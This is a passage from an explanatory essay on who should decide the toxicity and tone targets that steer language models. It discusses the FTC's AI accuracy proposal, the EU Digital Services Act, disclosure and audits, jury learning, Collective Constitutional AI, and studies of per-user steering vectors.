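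The groups also argue that the statement is politically biased. It lists correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'" among its examples of suspect aims. The order behind it builds on Executive Order 14319, which listed ideas, such as critical race theory and unconscious bias, that the administration objects to in models the government buys. The groups accept that the government may be free to set such terms for its own purchases, but not for everyone else's. They add that a later FTC could use the same power against models whose answers about climate science or vaccines it disagreed with.

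The digital rights group EFF asks the FTC to drop its AI policy proposal and return to its core work of protecting consumers (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). Fentonmiller (2026) objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

Some opponents share the FTC's dislike of state regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws is a serious problem, since companies can't build fifty versions of a chatbot and may end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. But it wants Congress to write a national framework and the FTC to address only state laws that obstruct trade between states. It also warns against federal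 "algorithmic speech policing."

The agency's best reply is that it would not be telling companies what their models must say. A company could avoid the charge of deception by telling consumers, truthfully and clearly, that it puts other aims ahead of the ones they asked for or would expect. On this reading, a company may sell a progressive or conservative chatbot as long as it doesn't sell it as impartial. Ordinary false advertising law works the same way.

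This reply is strong when a company has made a specific promise. If OpenAI secretly used system messages to slant ChatGPT's political answers, it would break its own published commitment, and the FTC could compare its conduct with that commitment without deciding which political answers were right. The joint commenters accept that the agency may pursue specific false statements that cause commercial harm. Anthropic's original, hidden safeguard for Claude Fable 5 also fits the theory better than Colorado's law does.

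The reply is much weaker when a company promises only that its model is helpful or reliable. The FTC would then have to decide how accurate consumers expect the model to be and whether an answer fell short, which is the judgement its critics don't want it to make. Compulsory disclaimers don't avoid the problem, because the FTC would still have to decide which models needed them.

### Whether there is an unsteered, accurate answer

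The FTC's theory wrongly equates an accurate answer with one that nobody has shaped. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) rejects the theory but concedes its appeal, since people do want accurate answers. The accurate answer to a factual question doesn't depend on what any model says. If Reed voted to close the library, a model that denies the vote is wrong.

Even with α set to zero, a model's output is unsteered only in a narrow sense, because it still reflects every earlier choice about data and training. Before a model learns to answer questions, it only continues text in the way its training data makes likely. If most of that text repeats a myth about the library vote, the model will most likely repeat it too. A company that then trains the model to check its claims is also steering it, in this case toward accuracy.

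The joint commenters go further and argue that accuracy makes no sense for a language model as a whole. That overstates the case, because researchers routinely measure how many factual questions a model answers correctly, though the result depends on which questions they choose. Suppose one model gets 90 percent of medical questions and 60 percent of history questions right, and another does the reverse. On a test with 80 medical and 20 history questions, the first scores 84 and the second 66. With 20 medical and 80 history questions, the scores are reversed. An agency that ranked models by overall accuracy would have to choose the mix of subjects.

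Accurate sentences can also mislead by omission. In the story, "Reed voted to close the library" and "Reed voted to close the library after accepting money from a developer" are both true. Neither is the only accurate answer to what happened, but leaving out the money would mislead a voter. Law on deception already covers such omissions. The test is whether the missing fact matters to the person relying on the statement, which is workable, although people will still argue about which facts matter.

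The facts of an event don't determine a correct tone for reporting it. "Hale called Reed a corrupt coward" and "Hale sharply criticised Reed's integrity and courage" report the same event with different force, and neither has the correct level of warmth or bluntness. Every tone is a choice, since even a flat summary follows a convention. Tone can still mislead in particular cases, as "alleged" would if a court had already convicted Reed.

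A better standard for tone is what the user asked for or what the company told the user to expect. If Hale asks for a blunt letter and a hidden vector softens it, anyone can compare the letter with the request and see that the company departed from it. If Hale doesn't specify a tone, the company has to pick one, and it can be open about that choice but can't claim the result is neutral.

### When the law asks for less harmful content

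The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. A company that does too little can face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

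The Act leaves other laws to define what is illegal. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. But the duty to reduce risk also covers some lawful speech, and critics object that its vagueness lets officials pressure companies without ordering them to remove anything. The joint commenters make a similar complaint about the FTC's proposal. Defenders of the Act can answer that it lists freedom of expression among the rights companies must protect, requires companies to explain why they remove posts, and lets users appeal.

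These rules fit standalone chatbots awkwardly, because legislators were thinking of search engines and services that spread users' posts. The rules apply more clearly to the replies Grok posts on X, because X is one of the platforms with the strictest duties.

The American and European approaches don't have to conflict. A company could reduce hateful content to meet European duties and tell American users what it does. It could also apply different settings in different places, which is easier with steering than with retraining because an operator can switch steering on or off for each request. The company would still have to decide which law applies when someone in Berlin asks for a summary that will appear on an American website. Applying the stricter rule everywhere would avoid that decision, but it would subject users in the other country to a rule based on a law they had no part in making.

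### What could give someone the right to choose

A company's most obvious claim to choosing the target is that it owns the model. It built the model, pays to run it and will take the blame for what the model writes. The joint commenters add a constitutional argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to display and how. If that reasoning extends to language models, American companies have a right to choose the target without government interference.

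A right against interference doesn't show that the company has chosen well or may hide the choice. The comparison with a newspaper is also imperfect, because a newspaper openly has an editorial line, whereas OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda and compares AI to basic internet infrastructure. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a public survey about the company's rules, states that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. A company can have legal editorial rights while disclaiming an editorial line, but people then have more reason to object when they find one. Ownership also gives the company no authority over Hale, who never agreed to its terms and whose words it may be rewriting.

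Experts can inform the choice of target. Engineers can measure how often a vector removes accusations along with insults, and linguists can explain why a classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse. People who ignore such findings will choose badly. But no experiment can determine how much abuse a councillor should have to tolerate. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, which is one of its reasons for writing rules. That argument applies to engineers as well as models. People outside the company also sometimes have the most relevant knowledge. For example, members of a forum for bereaved parents know better than any engineer which remarks hurt there.

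Law has an advantage over both because it can bind every company alike and courts can review it. It is a good basis for forbidding threats and defamation. But most choices about tone are legal, so a company that cites the law still has to explain why it picked one lawful target over another. Some laws also protect the powerful from criticism, as Thailand's law on insulting the king does, and a legal order of that kind explains a restriction without justifying it. The FTC's proposal has a further legal weakness because it rests on an executive order and an agency's reading of an old statute. R Street and the joint commenters disagree about much else, but both doubt that the agency can settle the matter without Congress.

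Elected governments, unlike companies, can claim a democratic mandate. This claim is strongest for a government's own services. If voters elect a council that promises plain, courteous letters, the council can reasonably steer the model that drafts them. The claim is much weaker when a government regulates private speech, because freedom of expression exists partly to protect people whom the majority dislikes. Mandates can also conflict, as they do in Colorado, where an order from the elected president challenges a law passed by elected state legislators. Neither election gives anyone a mandate to choose the tone of Hale's private letter to a neighbour, or to set limits for a user in Brisbane.

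These claims to authority work best together and within limits. A company that owns a model can refuse to let it threaten people, the law can support that refusal, and experts can check that the filter catches threats but not reports of threats. Nobody has the right to decide in secret, for everyone, how harshly a resident may describe a councillor.

### Disclosure, audit and the right to object

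Disclosure is the remedy that the FTC and many of its critics come closest to agreeing on, because it lets people choose without anyone deciding what they should prefer. How much it helps depends on what the company discloses. A reader of the library summary would learn almost nothing from "We may adjust outputs for safety." They would learn what is missing and where to find it from a notice beside the summary that reads "This version leaves out insults; the original posts contain some." Specific notices, like those Anthropic now gives when it reroutes a request, are also more useful than a general warning on every answer, which people would soon stop reading.

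A useful description of a steering vector would include the concept, the examples used to build it, who rated those examples, when the vector is active, how strong it is, and what else it is known to change. The company has to provide this description because a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable, as the refusals collected by the Oversight Board show, and some models are instructed not to give one. Publishing the intended settings isn't enough. The lines that xAI blamed came from old code that an update had switched back on, so they would not have appeared in a published copy of the intended prompt.

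An outside audit can catch such gaps between the stated target and the real one. OpenAI already measures how well its models follow the Spec. In a post of March 2026, OpenAI put the figure at 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Publishing scores that far from perfect is to the company's credit, but it wrote the rules, the tests and the report. It also covers each rule with only a few examples. Suppose a rule has ten test cases and a model breaks the rule one time in five. The chance that it passes all ten is

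0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. An independent auditor could run far more cases on the rules that matter most for speech, compare results across dialects and countries, and rerun them with α set to zero. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. An audit of this kind measures a company against a standard, and the standard has to come from somewhere. A model that removed every insult from every summary would pass perfectly if the published rule were to remove insults.

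People who disagree with the rule itself need a way to contest it. OpenAI takes public comments and has changed the Spec in response, though it decides which comments to accept. This process works better for general complaints than for complaints about a particular output. Hale complains that a summary on one website dropped an accusation of corruption. To act on that complaint, Hale would have to learn that a model wrote the summary, find out which company's model it was, and reach someone who could correct it. OpenAI's rules give no right to seek a correction to people who are neither customers nor users.

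Such a right would be easy to provide here. The website could link every summary to the original posts and let anyone named in a summary report a missing or altered claim. An editor could then restore "Hale accused Reed of taking a developer's money" without deciding whether Reed is a coward, and record the error so that the vector's developer can test the vector against it.

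## Letting users and communities set the target

A right of correction would let Hale restore one accusation to one summary, but the company would still set the standard for every other summary. Pluralists argue that if competent people disagree about what is toxic, developers should let different people or communities have different targets rather than apply one standard to everyone.

A single standard for toxicity fails more people than the usual test scores indicate. According to *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a toxicity classifier that scores 0.95 against majority labels scores only 0.73 when the test also counts the outvoted raters. (The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, so random guessing would score 0.5.) A better classifier couldn't close the whole gap, because any single verdict on a disputed comment contradicts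 some raters.

Developers could act on the pluralist proposal by choosing whose ratings count, asking the public for rules, or steering the model differently for each user.

### How much people disagree about good answers

Much of the research on personal targets uses *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

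Most participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values, with scores that averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely. Their ratings also differed when they asked nearly the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. One Llama model fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places when only those in Africa were.

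No model satisfied a majority, and in the American sample the most popular one had at most a 45 percent chance of winning when a participant compared it with three others. That figure overstates the disagreement between people, because random choice among four answers would give 25 percent, and one person may prefer different models for a recipe and for a question about abortion. PRISM also covers only English speakers on a crowdwork site, who rated answers of about 50 words from 2023 models. Participants rated the quality of the answers rather than their toxicity.

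### Choosing whose ratings count

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning method lets a developer choose which raters a classifier imitates. It uses the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey, which has five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. A program learns to predict how each rater would rate a new comment, based on the text, the rater's other ratings and the groups they belong to. The developer then describes the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example by reserving six seats for women. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The median of these averages is the verdict, and a verdict of 1 or more counts as toxic.

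Suppose the program predicts that former councillors would rate "Reed is a corrupt coward" 2.5 and that everyone else would rate it 0.3. With three former councillors on the jury, the average is

(3 × 2.5 + 9 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.85

and the comment is not toxic. With four, the average is 1.03 and it is. The software can search for the smallest change of jury that would reverse a verdict, so the developer would learn that one seat decides this case.

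Predicting each person's rating was much more accurate than predicting one rating for everybody. The average error fell from 0.90 to 0.61 points, and from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters, whose ratings the ordinary classifier had predicted least accurately. Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the original raters. These juries reversed about 14 percent of the ordinary classifier's decisions on average, mostly on comments the raters had disagreed about. The choice of jury therefore matters, but these results can't show that the moderators chose well. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. The jurors are also only predictions of individual ratings, so they can't discuss a comment and change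 one another's minds.

A newer method weights raters' judgments according to whom a text is about. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, trained a program to predict how raters from group *a* would judge a text about target group *t*. The developer then sets a weight π(a, t) for each pair of groups, and the weights for each target group must add up to 1.

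Suppose a post is about Asian people. The program predicts an 80 percent chance that an Asian rater would call it toxic and a 30 percent chance for a Black, Latino or white rater. Equal weights give

(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 ≈ 0.43

so the post passes. If all the weight goes to Asian raters, the result is 0.8 and the program flags it. The developer can change the weights without retraining anything, and the method needs to know only which group a rater belongs to, whereas jury learning keeps a profile of each person.

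In their tests, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to raters from the group that a post was about. On a hate speech dataset, their program reached an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the better of two older methods. When the program had to predict which group a post was about, as it would in practice, the F1 scores were 0.59 and 0.49. Even in the easier test, it missed almost half of the toxic posts about Asian people.

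Letting the targets of abuse decide what counts as toxic is reasonable for racial contempt, since they are more likely to recognise it and they bear the harm. But members of a group often disagree with one another, as the raters of reclaimed slurs did. The rule also works badly for criticism of the powerful. In the library quarrel, it would let councillors decide which criticism of councillors is toxic. Gupta and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately set the weights to favour a privileged group, and they want developers to disclose the weights.

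Both methods score text but don't steer a model. A developer could still use the scores to sort examples into toxic and neutral before computing a direction. That direction would then reflect the chosen raters' judgments.

### Rules from a public vote

Constitutional AI trains a model to prefer answers that better fit a set of written principles, using the model's own comparisons of possible answers. The company developing the model usually writes these principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public for them instead.

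The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, who had at least heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unclear, 275 statements remained.

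To choose among these statements, the researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They then calculated each statement's "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Two statements with the same overall agreement can therefore score differently, depending on how that agreement is split between the groups.

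| | Larger group | Smaller group | All voters | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Statement B | 100% | 58% | 86% | 0.58 |

The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only statement A would become a rule. An ordinary vote would treat them alike.

The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public's rules put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

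*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how companies align their models, objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication answers part of this objection, because a large group can't push through a rule that a smaller one rejects. But it protects only the groups that the sorting finds. If drag queens made up 1 percent of each opinion group, they could all vote against a rule on mock insults without affecting the result.

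The more serious problem for toxicity is that the process drops statements that divide people. One of the researchers' opening statements was that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive. If Hale's supporters agreed with it and Reed's didn't, it would fail, and so would its opposite, leaving the model with no rule for the case in dispute. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the rules that passed, so "be respectful" and "be honest" could both pass without settling what to do with "corrupt coward".

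The researchers wrote the 21 opening statements, merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and set the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They published their data so that others could check these choices. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed the rules. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet tested whether a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

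### A steering vector for each user

Training a separate model for every user would take too much compute, but a steering vector takes little. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) tested whether steering could fit Llama-3.1-8B to individual PRISM participants.

Diaconescu began with one vector for the whole population, a difference of means that pointed from rejected answers to preferred ones in 200 pairs. The personal vectors combined four directions, for toxicity, attacks on identity, profanity and threats:

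v(user) = w₁v(toxicity) + w₂v(identity attack) + w₃v(profanity) + w₄v(threat)

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the profanity direction is (1, 0) and the identity-attack direction is (0, 1). A user who mainly dislikes swearing might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which give the vector (0.8, 0.2). A user who mainly dislikes identity attacks might have the vector (0.2, 0.8). The same model would then swear less for the first user and make fewer identity attacks for the second.

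Participants never stated these weights, so Diaconescu inferred them in two ways. The first averaged the Perspective scores of the answers each participant had seen, and counted disliked answers more. If someone rated an answer with a profanity score of 0.5 at 20 out of 100, and one with a score of 0.05 at 90, the dislike weights would be 0.8 and 0.1, and the result for profanity would be

(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.45

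Diaconescu repeated the calculation for the other three properties and scaled the four results to add up to 1. The second method was to fit a statistical model to 26,762 choices between pairs of answers.

The first method's formula is flawed because a participant who rated every answer 50 would still get a higher weight for profanity than for threats if the answers contained more profanity. Slanina (2026) used a similar formula in a companion bachelor's thesis, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, and found that the weights mostly reflect what people were shown and, to a small but real extent, what they disliked.

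Diaconescu measured success in two ways. The first was the error, the average gap between the Perspective scores of the model's answer and those of the participant's preferred answer. At a strength of 0.6, the population vector reduced the error from 0.0215 to 0.0164, with nearly all of the improvement on sensitive or borderline subjects. The second was the share of cases in which steering raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, where 50 percent is chance.

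| Steering | Lowest p-value for the error | Significant after correction? | Cases moved toward the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector for everyone | 0.007 | Yes | 54.3% |
| Personal, weights from dislikes | 0.035 | No | 59.9% |
| Personal, weights from choices | 0.035 | No | 55.3% |

Someone who runs many tests will get some low p-values by luck, so researchers apply a stricter threshold. Diaconescu reports that only the population vector passed it, but even that result is fragile. Its p-value of 0.007 is below 0.01, the threshold Diaconescu's procedure sets for the lowest of five p-values (0.05/5). But the thesis compared 13 settings altogether, and the threshold for the lowest of 13 would be about 0.004.

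Personal steering does best in the last column, but each percentage has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the differences between the methods are within sampling error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a vector made for one person suits that person better than the vector made for everyone. The effects were also tiny. On Perspective's scale of 0 to 1, the population vector moved the answers about 0.005 closer to their targets on average, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

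Steering also made some answers worse. One participant wrote, "I think assisted suicide should be illegal." The unsteered model replied with a question, and its reply had a toxicity score of 0.118. The participant's preferred answer engaged with the opinion and scored 0.163. With the population vector, the model gave a hedged answer that scored 0.047. A standard toxicity test would have counted this as an improvement, even though the answer was further from what the participant wanted.

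That example depends on Perspective's score for the preferred answer, and the whole experiment relies on Perspective's scores. They helped select the examples for the four directions, supplied the weights in the first method, and set the target. The experiment didn't use participants' own ideas of toxicity. If someone preferred an answer because it was accurate, its toxicity score still became that person's target. If Perspective wrongly gave a high score to a friendly answer in African American English, a participant who liked the answer would appear to want more toxicity. A system built this way can adjust the level of toxicity for each user, but only as Perspective defines toxicity. The share of cases moved toward the preferred answer is a better measure because the target is the answer itself, but the experiment was too small to distinguish the methods on that measure.

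Slanina, who also used Perspective to score toxicity, found better evidence that a toxicity profile can carry information specific to a person. The method had the same model write eight answers to each prompt and picked the one that best fitted the participant's profile, which reduced the error by 23 to 28 percent. When Slanina swapped participants' profiles at random, the improvements no longer matched the kinds of toxicity that each person disliked most. But every version of the method chose milder answers than participants preferred. One participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women. The participant preferred an answer that addressed the supporters' arguments, but one version picked a vaguer answer with a toxicity score of 0.02 instead of 0.24.

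### What a personal setting can decide

Even if personal steering worked perfectly, developers would have to decide how far to allow it. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues set out the arguments for and against. Users who control how a model writes to them no longer have to accept the tastes of a few developers and the fewer than a hundred raters companies have often relied on. People who write in a dialect, or whose values differ from the majority's, have the most to gain. Without having to persuade anyone else, a drag queen could have a model that trades mock insults, and a bereaved parent could have one that never writes that everything happens for a reason.

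These benefits may not reach the people who need them. If the default suits the majority, minorities have to correct it themselves. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that elaborate personal settings may mainly help people who are good with technology. A fairer default would still help people who never open the settings.

Recording users' preferences can also compromise their privacy, because a list of the insults someone objects to can reveal that person's religion, sexuality or politics. A system that infers these preferences from conversations may also sort people into categories they never chose. Asking users directly is more open, but takes more of their time.

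The fear of echo chambers rests mostly on comparisons with social media and on the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Reducing toxicity could also hide opposing views from a reader who dislikes swearing but still wants to hear them. For example, a resident who asked for polite summaries might never learn that Hale had accused Reed of corruption. A setting that hid insults behind a visible marker would avoid this.

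Personal choice is weakest as a justification when the text affects somebody else. Others have little reason to object if a user wants to read Hale's post with every insult intact, but if the same user wants a hundred insulting messages to send to Reed, Reed has a stake in the setting and no control over it. As Diaconescu points out, anyone could reverse the vector's sign, so a system that lets users lower toxicity must also limit how far they can raise it.

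### Who sets the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues conclude that users should choose within limits set by society. An earlier version of their paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), arranges these limits in three tiers. Governments set the outermost ones, the organisations that supply a model can add their own, and users choose freely within both. A user could then ask for crude jokes but not threats. OpenAI's rules already work similarly, except that OpenAI writes most of the limits itself.

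The arrangement is sensible for threats, where almost everyone agrees. In disputed cases, it shifts the argument to the limits set by the two upper tiers, government and company. If a company forbids insults to named people, Hale's supporters have no setting that suits them. Citizens whose government forbids insulting the king have no setting that allows a satirical poem. A government or company could leave users almost no choice and still call the system personalised. Kirk and colleagues recognise the difficulty and treat the question of who decides as open.

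One partial answer is to require a stronger reason for a limit than for a default. Whoever sets the limit would have to name the people it protects and explain why a user's choice would harm them. Protecting Reed from a hundred abusive messages would meet that requirement, but some people's dislike of harsh words about councillors would not, because they can change their own settings. People would still disagree about some cases. If someone asks for racist jokes to read alone, some will say that nobody is harmed, and others that such jokes feed a contempt that will eventually hurt other people.

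A public vote like the one Huang and colleagues held may work better for setting limits than for settling disputed questions, because it selects rules that opposing groups both accept. A rule against threats would probably pass, while a rule about insulting officials would fail, leaving the matter to users. But a thousand Americans have no authority to set limits for people in Thailand or Brazil. People who are often the targets of abuse would also need a say, even if they don't use the model.

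### When many people read the same text

Personal settings work best for text that only one person reads. Suppose the town's website publishes the summary of the library quarrel and steers it to each visitor's settings. Reed's supporters read that two residents disagreed, while Hale's supporters read about a "corrupt coward". At the next council meeting they would argue about the summary, and some of them wouldn't know that the other side had read a different version. A shared record needs one version, so somebody has to choose a standard for the whole community.

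Communities can set their own target without adopting a company's standard. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site whose members test different juries together and agree on one. They reserve four of its twelve seats according to the subject of the article, so that more women judge comments on articles about women's rights. A forum for bereaved parents could fill all twelve seats with bereaved parents.

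The size and makeup of the group that decides affect how well its choice serves everyone. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate panels that picked one model for a whole population. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people rated poorly. Panels of 100 men tended to pick models that served everyone else less well. Panels of 100 white Americans did at least as well as representative panels for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, which a community would miss if it checked only average satisfaction.

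A community's majority can therefore impose its taste on a minority, just as a company can. A council has more reason than a football forum to protect the people it outvotes, because residents who dislike the standard set for the town's website can't change towns as easily as fans can change forums. The council could publish one agreed summary, keep the original posts beside it, and let readers hide the insults on their own screens. Readers could then choose what they see without changing the record of what Hale said.
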